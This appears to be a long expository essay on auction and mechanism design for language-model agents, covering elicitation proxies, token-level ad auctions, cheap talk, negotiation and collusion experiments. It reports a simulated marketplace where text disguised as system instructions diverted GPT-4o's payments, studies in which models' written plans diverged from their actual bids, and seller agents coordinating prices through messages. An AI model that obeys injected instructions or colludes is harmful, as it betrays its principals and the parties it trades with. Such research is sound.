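When values are interdependent, the payment rule has to change. Suppose our three bidders have private estimates of 10, 7 and 4, and the item is worth to each bidder its own estimate plus half the sum of the others'. The values are then 15.5, 14 and 12.5. If the winner paid the second-highest value, the first bidder could report an estimate of 8 instead of 10 and still win. This would lower the runner-up's calculated value, and therefore the price, from 14 to 13.

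The remedy is to charge the winner what the item would be worth to it at the lowest estimate with which it could still have won. That estimate is 7, so the price is 7 + ½(7 + 4) = 12.5, whether the winner reports 10 or 8. Reporting honestly is now each bidder's best strategy if the others are honest, which is a weaker guarantee than Vickrey's.

Novikov gives the limits of this approach for values of the form θᵢ + γ Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ, where γ is the weight on the others' estimates. The approach can make honesty optimal in this sense if γ is below 1. Ruling out every other result that rational bidders might reach, whatever they believe about one another, also requires γ to lie strictly between −1/(n − 1) and 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of bidders. With three bidders the upper limit is one half, so the example narrowly fails this second condition.

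Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001) that in general no mechanism both selects the most valuable outcome and makes honesty optimal when a participant's private information has several dimensions and affects what the outcomes are worth to others.

For example, the security agent may put a low value on Z because its department would find Z's product awkward to use, or because it has learned that Z's subcontractor is careless. Only the second reason should concern finance and sales. If both reasons lead the agent to the same values for X, Y and Z, no payment based on the reports can give it an incentive to answer differently in the two cases, even though the best supplier for the company may differ. Writing in English lets the agent state which reason applies, but doesn't give it an incentive to do so truthfully.

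### Values that change

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment to participants whose values change as they receive new information. In every period, each participant reports its current information, and the mechanism selects the allocation with the highest expected total value, giving less weight to later periods. Each participant pays for the harm its presence in that period does to the others, including any effect on their value in later periods. Honest reporting is then optimal whatever has happened before, provided that the others report honestly, and nobody ever gains by withdrawing.

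The simplest example is a queue for a facility that completes one job per period. Suppose the jobs are worth 10, 7 and 4, and each period of delay reduces a job's value by 10%. The job worth 10 goes first and delays the other two by one period. Without it, they would have been worth 7 and 3.6, so its owner pays the cost of the delay, which is 0.70 + 0.36 = 1.06. The owner of the second job pays 0.40 when that job's turn comes, and the owner of the last pays nothing. In a one-off auction for a single slot, the winner would have paid 7, because the job worth 7 would have missed out altogether instead of waiting.

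In the queue example, all the information arrives at the start. Bergemann and Välimäki also consider a licence that the seller allocates again each period, and a bidder learns what it is worth only by holding it. The mechanism may give the licence to a bidder whose current expected value is not the highest, because a trial could reveal that the licence is worth much more to that bidder. With two bidders, the holder pays the other's current expected value. A mechanism that collected reports only once could not achieve the efficient result.

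Chopra and colleagues' criticism that auctions assume static preferences therefore applies to Vickrey's auction but not to auction theory as a whole. Still, the dynamic mechanism would not cover the departments' discussion. It keeps the assumptions of private values and utility linear in money. It also requires that participants' information be independent and that everyone know from the start the probabilities with which each participant's information may change. A sales department could lower its value for Z after using the product and liking it less than expected, but the proof would no longer hold if the department did so because of something the security agent wrote.

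### When the best bid is easy to see

A sealed second-price auction has the same logic as an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. Yet people bid closer to their values in the clock auction. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness as an explanation. A mechanism has this property if every participant has a strategy such that, wherever the participant could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

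A bidder with a value of 10 sees the clock at 6. If it plans to stay until 10, it will at worst gain nothing, which is also what it gets by leaving now. Once the price reaches 10, staying can at best gain nothing. In the sealed auction, a bid of 10 may lose and gain nothing, while a bid of 12 gains 10 if all the rivals bid zero. Bidding 10 is still the best strategy, but to see this the bidder must compare the two bids against the same rival bids, case by case, as Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains.

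Obvious strategy-proofness is a demanding standard that ordinary median voting fails, according to Novikov, even though the median is strategy-proof. For a single item, the ascending auction meets the standard and gives the item to the bidder who values it most. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) covers the harder case of bidders who want combinations of items.

Obvious strategy-proofness may also explain less of people's behaviour than Li proposed. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a "passive clock", which is not obviously strategy-proof because bidders have the same moves as in the sealed auction. It still removed about half the difference in bidding errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting bidders act as the price rose, which makes a clock auction obviously strategy-proof,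 removed only a further 12%, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

### Bidding by models that are told their value

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether the clock also helps language models. Three copies of a model bid against one another. The prompt told each copy its value, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, so nothing had to be inferred from a brief. The clock rose in steps of 50 cents and did not reveal when rivals left. Zhu and colleagues chose four older models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes, and recorded the average difference in dollars between bid and value:

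| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too little in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too much. The clock auction reduced the average error for every model, though only slightly for Gemini. A clock auction doesn't reveal the highest price its winner would have accepted, so it records errors less completely than sealed bids do. The losing bidders dropped out within about a dollar of their values on average.

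The models wrote a short plan before each bid, most often to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but a sound strategy is to bid one's value when the winner pays the second-highest bid and above it when the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o said it would bid below its value in 66% of its plans for the first kind of auction, 68% for the second and 60% for the third, which suggests that it applied the same habit to all three.

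Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed auction and changed only the prompt. Telling the models that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, and setting out the two possible results, winning and losing, cut it to $1.29. Both reductions were significant as planned comparisons but fell just short of significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested.

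The models' bids improved without their stated reasoning improving. None of the 600 plans they wrote after reading the sentence about winning and paying repeated its point. Conversely, a prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. The main counts came from a keyword search, which can miss paraphrases, but another language model that judged the plans more generously found an explanation of why honesty is safe in only 2.7% of them. In the clock auction, Claude dropped out close to its value whether or not its plan stated the rule for leaving. Someone who checks an agent's bidding by reading its explanations could therefore think the bidding is better or worse than it is.

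Some prompts made the bids worse. Asking the models to predict what their rivals would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, although the best bid does not depend on what rivals do. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71. So a principal who asks for caution could get lower bids from such a model, even in an auction where bidding low offers no protection.

More capable models hardly make these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues gave the sealed auction to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were off by an average of 3 cents. 45% of the models' plans included an explanation of why honest bidding is safe. Underbidding was a weakness of the older models, and the helpful prompts had almost nothing to improve in the stronger ones.

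Two of the models were still misled when the highest rival bid was called the bidder's "price to win", which accurately describes the second-price rule. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the usual description, but its average error rose to $8.70 with this wording. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values.

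## Turning written wishes into rankings and prices

Zhu and colleagues told every bidder in their auctions what the item was worth to it. The departments' briefs contain no such figure, so somebody has to turn a statement like "Customer data must stay safe" into a ranking of X, Y and Z, or into a sum of money for each. Economists call this step elicitation. The principal may fill in a form, answer a series of questions, or write a paragraph from which a language model infers the ranking or the sums.

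### Why nobody can report everything

A bidder for one item has to value only that item, but a bidder for the 20 offices faced more than a million bundles. There are 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty bundles of m items, and the value of one bundle can't always be calculated from the values of the others. For example, a pair of shoes is worth more than twice as much as a single shoe. At one bundle per second, valuing them all would take 12 days for 20 items and 34 years for 30.

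In general, an auction cannot avoid lengthy communication by asking only about the bundles that affect the result. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it, meaning that each bidder, given its own price list, would choose the bundle it receives. With unrestricted values, this takes at least as much communication as one bidder's complete list of values, even if everyone answers truthfully.

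An example with two items, A and B, shows why. The first bidder values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 10. The second bidder values each bundle at 10 minus the first bidder's value for the remaining items, which makes 7 for A, 6 for B and 10 for the pair. Every division of the items is then worth 10 in total. If the first bidder's value for A rose to 4.1 and the second bidder's values stayed the same, the only best division would give A to the first bidder and B to the second.

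Suppose that two different lists of values, v and w, each paired with its own mirror image, led to the same conversation. Each bidder answers only from its own values, so swapping the mirror images would leave the conversation and the result unchanged. The result would have to be the best division both for v with w's mirror image and for w with v's mirror image. That is possible only if v and w differ by the same amount on every bundle. They agree on the empty bundle, which is worth nothing, so they would have to be the same list, which means that different lists need different conversations.

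Even a rough answer can require a lot of communication. With two bidders, selling everything as a single bundle to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal showed that to guarantee any more than half, the bidders must in the worst case send at least 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 155 million for 30, or roughly 23,000 and 19 million characters of plain text. Because the bound is on the number of bits sent, it applies to English as much as to numbers.

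The bound assumes that a bidder's values could be almost anything. When the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, one price per item is enough, and when they are identical, a close approximation takes little communication. A language model can supply similar prior knowledge. For example, it can guess that someone who wants a tablet will pay more for the matching pencil than someone who doesn't. Its guesses will be best for bidders with ordinary tastes.

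### A proxy that guesses between questions

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built an auction on this idea. Each bidder talks only to a proxy, a program that bids for it. In every round, the auctioneer collects a list of bundles and values from each proxy, works out the best allocation and a set of prices, and asks whether each bidder is content with its bundle at its price. If any bidders are not, their proxies revise their lists and another round begins.

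An older kind of proxy uses only structured questions. When its bidder would prefer a different bundle, it queries the bidder for that bundle's value, then removes items one at a time to find out which ones matter. The most successful language-model proxy starts with an open question that it generates itself. It uses the answer and a description of the auction to estimate a value for every bundle it has not queried, then multiplies the estimates by 0.75 to avoid bidding more than the bidder would pay.

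With this proxy, the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value after two exchanges between bidder and proxy, compared with ten for the older proxy. Without the open question, it took four. Another version, in which the model chose the questions but estimated nothing, also took about ten, so the speed came from the estimates rather than better questions. To close the remaining gap, Huang and colleagues made a hybrid that switches to structured questions after ten rounds and gradually shrinks its estimates. It reached the best allocation but needed about ten more exchanges than the older proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

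No people took part. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 27 imaginary bidders, answered questions on their behalf, and served as the proxy. The researchers obtained each bidder's value for all 64 bundles of six items, counting the empty one, and compared the auction's results with those values. Gemini 1.5 Flash derived broadly similar values from the same descriptions, so the descriptions are at least clear to more than one language model. But each description is unusually complete, with dollar values for some bundles and a method for working out the others, whereas the finance department's brief has neither.

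### Simulated students and real workers

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how business schools assign courses. At some schools, students enter a value for each course on a form, with adjustments for pairs of courses, and they make mistakes. In the study, each student also wrote one description of their preferences in ordinary prose. A language model read the description and chose between two timetables on the student's behalf about 300 times. These choices trained a separate statistical model of the student's values, which then determined the student's timetable.

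Students received timetables worth 19.3% more on average than with the form alone. When students answered 20 such questions themselves, the gain was 14.2%. Yet the language model was right only about 72% of the time, and about 60% without instructions to reason step by step. Many unreliable answers can still produce a good estimate. Soumalias and colleagues proved that under their training method, the true values remain a best fit as long as more than half the answers are right.

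In practice, accuracy just above 50% was not enough. When a program that answered correctly at a fixed rate replaced the language model, timetables improved by 26.5% at 70% accuracy and by 4.3% at 60%, but became 14.2% worse at 55%. Timetables improved less with the language model than with the program at a similar accuracy. This may be because the program's mistakes were independent of one another, while the language model's were more systematic and so cancelled out less, though the margins of error are wide enough to leave some doubt.

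These students were simulated too. Each had known numeric utilities, which a model rewrote as prose without numbers, so the researchers could check every answer exactly. Every course had unlimited places, so the figures leave out competition between students. The proxy was weakest on comparisons that depended on numerical trade-offs, such as the one the finance agent has to make between X's price and its chance of survival.

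In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 online workers to write a paragraph advising a friend on which tasks to choose for them, and then to rank 50 tasks. A language model turned each worker's paragraph into utilities using von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, with the worker's top-ranked task set at 1 and the task that seemed to fit the paragraph worst set at 0.

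The inferred order agreed with the workers' own rankings much better than chance, but those rankings were a poor standard for judging it. Fully sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes about 39 moves, and the average worker's final list was only 19 moves away from the order first shown. Most people placed their favourites at the top and left the middle alone. The inferred order agreed more closely with the rankings of workers who had moved more tasks.

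Rusak and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which 704 of the workers returned two days later and chose between up to three tasks without knowing where each came from. One task came from a simulated market that used the inferred utilities and gave everyone the same budget of artificial money. Another came from a procedure in which people take turns in random order, using their own rankings. The third was the result of applying for a single task. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45% chose the task from the single application and 35% chose the one based on their own rankings, which leaves about 20% for the one based on inferred utilities. That last share rose substantially when many people wanted the same tasks, but the task based on the workers' own rankings was then the most popular.

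A half-sorted ranking did better in both conditions, so the claim that people preferred the model's matches under heavy competition is too strong. The comparison also changed both the source of the preferences and the mechanism that used them, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to the model's inferences.

### Writing instructions or showing past choices

A principal who finds it hard to describe a preference may still act on it consistently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. An agent given only the instructions predicted 71% of the new choices and one given only the earlier choices predicted 74%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Just two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

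Most of the shortfall came from how people wrote their instructions. When a model wrote the instructions from the same information, an agent that followed them did about as well as one that saw the choices. A paragraph can evidently describe a person's attitude to risk well enough for this, but people have trouble writing one. They also couldn't tell which method suited them, since the share who picked the more accurate agent was not significantly above half.

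This test is more direct than the other three because it compares the agents' predictions with what the same people later chose for themselves. The gap between the methods is small, and choosing between lotteries is simpler than choosing between suppliers. Still, the finance department could easily attach its last few comparable purchases to its brief.

### A wrong value in an honest auction

*Agentic LLMs and Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Picard, Yeoh and Zivan, 2026) points out that when language models translate prose into formal statements, the results are often well formed but differ in meaning from the original. An auctioneer can't tell from a bid alone that it is based on a misreading.

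Suppose an item is worth 6 to a principal, but the principal's brief is enthusiastic and the proxy infers a value of 12. In a second-price auction where the only rival bids 7, the proxy bids 12, wins and pays 7, so the principal loses 1. If the proxy had inferred the right value, it would have bid 6, lost the auction and paid nothing. If the rival bid its true value, the item also went to the buyer who values it less.

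The auction is strategy-proof, and the proxy reported exactly what it believed, but it bid 12 when the principal's true value was 6. Strategy-proofness is defined in terms of the participant's true preferences, so here it guarantees only that bidding 6 would have been at least as good for the principal as bidding 12. It does not protect the principal from a proxy that is mistaken about the true value.

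Many errors do no harm. If the rival had bid 5, the proxy would have won and paid 5 with either inference, and if the rival had bid 13, it would have lost with either. Only a rival bid between the true value v and the inferred value w makes a difference. If the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20, the expected loss is

(w − v)² / 40,

which is 0.9 in this case. Halving the error would reduce the loss to a quarter, and an underestimate of the same size would cost as much in missed bargains.

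Errors that average out across bidders can still hurt the winner. Suppose three bidders each value an item at 6, and their proxies infer 9, 8 and 1. The average inferred value is correct, but the first bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid of 8 and loses 2, because the auction selects the proxy with the largest overestimate.

A discount like the one Huang and colleagues used only replaces some overbids with underbids. Multiplying by 0.75 turns the inferred 12 into 9, which still beats the rival's 7. It also turns a correct inference of 6 into 4.5, so the bidder would lose to a rival bid of 5 and miss a gain of 1. The discount makes more sense in their auction, where a bidder may have to pay whatever value its proxy reported.

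Rankings are less sensitive than prices to errors in the inferred values. If the proxy infers values of 12 and 10 for two suppliers worth 6 and 5, both are twice the true value, but a ballot based on them would still rank the suppliers correctly.

### Exaggerating to one's own agent

The enthusiastic brief could have been deliberate. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, worked out what a principal can gain by misleading its own proxy. The gain is the best result any brief could have produced minus the result of an honest one, both measured by the principal's true preferences. When a proxy bids the stated value in a second-price auction, the gain is zero. Someone who values the item at 6 and writes as if it were worth 12 only risks the loss described above.

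The same proxy would be a bad delegate in an auction where winners pay their own bids. An honest principal would pay the item's full value whenever it won, and so gain nothing. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the principal and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A principal who claims a value of 5 wins half the time and gains 5 with each win, for an average gain of 2.5 per auction.

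With a cautious proxy, the principal can gain by exaggerating instead. Suppose that in the same auction the proxy bids 40% of the stated value, although the best bid is half the true value. If the principal is honest, the proxy bids 4, for an average gain of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If the principal claims a value of 12.5, the proxy bids 5, and the average gain rises slightly to 2.5.

Dube proved that this is a general problem with restrictions on proxies. If a restriction stops the honest brief from producing the best result, but another brief still produces it, the principal gains by writing the other brief. A restriction avoids this only if it stops every brief from producing the best result or doesn't change the results honest principals get. When Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, inflating the report benefited the principal with every one.

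The argument covers misreadings too. If a proxy reliably doubles its principal's value, the principal can benefit from sounding less keen, but has to know which way the proxy errs and which words will correct it. Huang and colleagues, who assumed that bidders are truthful with their proxies, suggest that people may be discouraged from lying because it is hard even to define a profitable lie in free text. That seems plausible for a single auction, but a department that uses the same proxy every month will have many chances to learn what works.

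### Bidding for influence over a text

Sometimes a participant has no valuation for a proxy to infer. An airline and a hotel might share one advertisement, and neither has a price for every sentence that could appear in it. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction for this case. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid, and the auction builds the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every model gives its probabilities for the next token, a rule combines them according to the bids, and the auction draws the next token from the combined distribution.

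*Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example with three models and bids of 1, 2 and 2. The first model gives the word "Large" a probability of 80%, the second 100% and the third 0%. The bid-weighted average is (0.8 + 2 + 0) / 5, or 56%.

The design assumes very little about what the advertisers want. Suppose an advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. A final mixture of 70% and 30% is better for the advertiser than 80% and 20%, because both differ from the model's probabilities in the same direction and the first differs less. Mixtures of 50–50 and 80–20 are unranked, because one gives the first token too little probability and the other gives it too much. In general, one mixture is better than another if, for every token, it differs from the model's probability in the same direction and by no more. This gives a partial order,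 meaning that some pairs of outcomes are left unranked.

Dütting and colleagues then impose two requirements. An advertiser should pay more if and only if it gets a better mixture, and which of two bids gets it the better mixture should not depend on what other advertisers bid. Any auction that meets both requirements is equivalent to one with a monotone rule, under which raising a bid never makes the mixture worse for the bidder. The weighted average is monotone because a higher bid moves every probability in a straight line towards the bidder's own.

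A weighted geometric average, which also has a basis in how developers train language models, is not monotone. Suppose two advertisers want three tokens to appear with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both want the first token half the time, but with equal bids the geometric rule gives it a probability of 5/9. An advertiser that raised its bid from zero to match the other's would therefore have moved that token's probability away from what both wanted.

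Monotonicity makes a second-price payment possible. Suppose the next word will be either "Alpha", which the airline wants, or "Beta", which the hotel wants, and the hotel has bid 2. If the airline bids b, the weighted average gives "Beta" a probability of 2/(b + 2). The auction draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and prints "Beta" if that probability exceeds r, and "Alpha" otherwise. For any given r, there is then a critical bid,

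2(1 − r) / r,

at which the word switches from "Beta" to "Alpha". If r is 0.5, the critical bid is 2, so an airline that bid 3 gets its word and pays 2. If r is 0.25, the critical bid is 6, and the airline gets "Beta" and pays nothing. Averaged over all values of r, a bid of 3 costs about 0.63 per word.

The critical bid has the same role as the rival's bid in Vickrey's auction, because the airline's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If having "Alpha" instead of "Beta" were worth exactly 3 to the airline, no other bid would serve it better than 3. The auction does not need that figure as an input. The airline does not have to price every possible text, but it still has to choose a bid, which means deciding how much influence is worth.

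The proofs also assume that the auctioneer can see each model's true probabilities. Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could gain by falsifying them, partly because language models do not plan ahead. This argument was easier to accept in 2023, when models did not yet reason at length before answering.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, reports a trial in which the advertisement changed as intended when the hotel's share of the bids grew, from promoting only the airline, to a joint offer, to promoting only the hotel. With 60% of the weight on the airline, the weighted average produced a fluent sentence offering a week at the hotel for $1,000, although neither advertiser's instructions had mentioned a price.

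## Free conversation between agents with competing interests

Agents that negotiate directly write to each other, unlike the airline and the hotel, whose words were combined into one advertisement by a formula. Each agent can write whatever it likes and decides how much of the other's text to believe. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Much of what agents write before a deal is cheap talk, including "this is our final offer".

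### What survives a small conflict of interest

Suppose the company has chosen Z, and the finance agent must decide how much to spend on extra safeguards. The security agent has inspected Z's systems and knows the risk m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Finance wants its spending, measured on the same scale, to equal m, while security wants it to equal m + 0.1. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the actual spending and the amount it wants.

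If finance believed every number, security would report 0.1 too much. Finance would then subtract 0.1, security would add 0.2, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the better-informed party in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

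With two messages, "low" and "high", let a be the risk at which security switches from one to the other. Finance spends the middle of whichever interval it hears, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. At the switching point security must be indifferent, so its ideal has to lie halfway between those two amounts:

a + 0.1 = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = 0.3.

Finance therefore spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the risk is 0.3, security would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers the spending that follows "low" when the risk is lower than 0.3 and the spending that follows "high" when the risk is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

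A third message can't be used, because the same condition makes each interval longer than the one before by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to at least 1.2 on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages can't be used, so finance gains nothing by listening.

The vague report still cuts finance's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. Complete honesty would cut finance's loss to zero and security's from 0.041 to 0.01. Security would be willing to promise honesty before its inspection, but afterwards it would want to exaggerate, and finance knows this.

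### Committing to a way of reporting

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies what happens when the sender can make such a promise binding. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

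The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, it points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

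If the prosecutor could simply announce a verdict, he would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him and acquit. When the parties' interests move closer together, the receiver does better in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, provided the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium, but in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the sender may communicate less. Cheap talk is usually the better description of conversation between agents, because one agent normally can't read another's instructions, and nothing obliges the other to report everything it finds.

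### Order, wording and repetition

In both models, a message affects the receiver only through the information it carries. If the two departments swapped the meanings of "low" and "high", nothing would change. It also wouldn't matter which message came first or how often the sender repeated it, unless that revealed something. This premise may not hold for language-model agents. Wang and Zhang reversed some models' votes in a life-or-death choice by rewording the choice, even with no other agent present.

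*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of order in a simulated market where customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one of the offers they received. Every model tested favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never won. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, choosing the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often wherever it appeared in the list.

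Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents accepted the first offer that was good enough. If so, they never compared the offers, and the result doesn't show that they judged the first one better. Either way, a business gains more from replying quickly than from offering a low price. Delivering all offers together at a deadline would remove the advantage of speed, and the even choices from the search results give some hope that stronger models would then compare the offers fairly.

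When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Early acceptance may also explain this drop, because agents that write to more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get an unsuitable offer first.

Some businesses in this market claimed false awards in their descriptions or included text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but the fake instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments. The fake instructions breach the premise more clearly than the false awards do, because they can work without telling the customer's agent anything about the food, while a false award is an ordinary lie that works only if the reader believes it.

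Repetition had a different effect in an experiment by Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*. They entered automated sellers in a public competition where a seller sees the quality of each unit, recommends it or not, and a buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price, for 20 rounds. Let p be the chance that a unit is good, v what a good unit is worth to the buyer, and c the price. Bad units are worth nothing. A Bayesian buyer who knows the seller's policy will follow its recommendations as long as it recommends no more than a share

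q* = min{1, [p/(1 − p)] × (v/c − 1)}

of the bad units. With p = 0.3 and v = 2c, the share is 3/7, the same as the prosecutor's.

Sellers were randomly assigned to recommend 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of bad units in 7,391 games, 6,425 of which entered the main tests. In some games, buying blind was profitable on average, so a Bayesian buyer would have bought everything from a seller that recommended everything. Actual buyers bought 80.7% of the units from such sellers and 61.3% from honest ones. This difference of 19.4 percentage points is 52% of the Bayesian prediction. Where buying blind was not profitable, recommending everything lowered sales by 6.7 points, as the theory predicts.

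Purchases from dishonest sellers that recommended everything fell by 12.3 points more between the early and late rounds than purchases from honest sellers. Wording made no clear difference. A bare "Yes" or "No" sold as well as the standard message, and more persuasive prose sold 4.4 points less, though the margin of error includes zero. On wording, these results favour the classical premise, but they are weaker evidence about language models because the pool of opponents also included humans and the sellers followed fixed rules.

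A second entry suggests that eloquence was not essential in the competition. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, used a program that sent stock phrases and never called a language model, and their account finished 26th of 71. The terms of an offer mattered a great deal, but not as equilibrium theory predicts. In one set of bargaining games, opponents accepted exactly half the money 83% of the time and 48% of it only 61%. In replays of earlier games, the program placed at least five percentile points lower with pure equilibrium play than with offers fitted to what opponents usually accepted.

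### Bargaining with something to hide

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests nine models in a supply-chain game with private information. A seller and a buyer take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer names a quantity and a total payment, and may include a message. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, because the seller will ask for more if it knows how valuable the trade is.

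The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the 2,160 main negotiations (the whole study had 9,840) and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They also used their private information roughly as theory predicts. Buyers with high demand posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers signalled their position in 64.7%. But impatient buyers pretended least, although the theory predicts that they should pretend most.

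The division of the surplus also moved in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. Each prompt stated how much both sides would lose by delay. When delay hurt the buyer far more than the seller, the buyer received 40% of the surplus, compared with a prediction of about 13%. When it hurt the seller far more, the buyer received 71%, compared with a prediction of 91%. Buyers gained little from making the first offer, receiving 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. This is consistent with the marketplace result, because an early offer there could shut out rival businesses, and a negotiation between two parties has no such rivals.

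Holding out seemed to get sellers a larger share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out almost half a round longer than GPT-5-mini did. Both pairings used the same payoffs and costs of delay, so the principals' preferences cannot explain the difference. The split also varied by developer. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

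Some of the weaker models harmed their own principals directly. Among the three lowest-tier models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the agents had instructions in their prompt to reject such contracts. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations for the middle tier and none for the top tier. A few lines of code could check each contract for a loss before the agent signs it.

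### Why a private channel undermines an auction

Strategy-proofness protects against a false report by one participant at a time, but not against two participants who agree on their reports beforehand, which a conversation lets them do.

In the earlier second-price auction, with just the two bidders who value the item at 10 and 7, honest bidding gives the first a gain of 3, the second nothing and the seller 7. If the bidders write to each other first and agree that the second will bid zero, the first wins and pays nothing, for a gain of 10. If it then passes 3.50 to the second, they end up with 6.50 and 3.50, which is better for both than honest bidding, while the seller loses 7.

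The second-price rule helps sustain the agreement because the first bidder still bids 10, so the second would lose money by outbidding it. If winners paid their own bids and the first bidder bid 1 as agreed, the second could bid 2 and gain 5, more than its promised 3.50. The agreement can still fail in the second-price case because the winner may refuse to make the side payment once it has the item. A seller can limit its loss with a reserve price. If it refused to sell for less than 5, it would receive 5 here, but it would sell nothing if both bidders valued the item at 4.

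The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is no safer. In the departments' auction, sales and security paid 12 thousand pounds between them. If the two agents agree to claim a value of 100 thousand each for Z, Z would win even if either one were absent. Neither changes the result for the others, so neither pays. They need no side payment, and one message, "let's both say 100 for Z", is enough to arrange it.

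Language-model agents try to coordinate when they can message each other. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1. In ten sessions they could send one message a round to all the other sellers, and in another ten they could not. Nothing in the prompt suggested using the messages to collude. When the sellers could message each other, their written reasoning showed more intent to coordinate, and their asking prices were higher and closer together.

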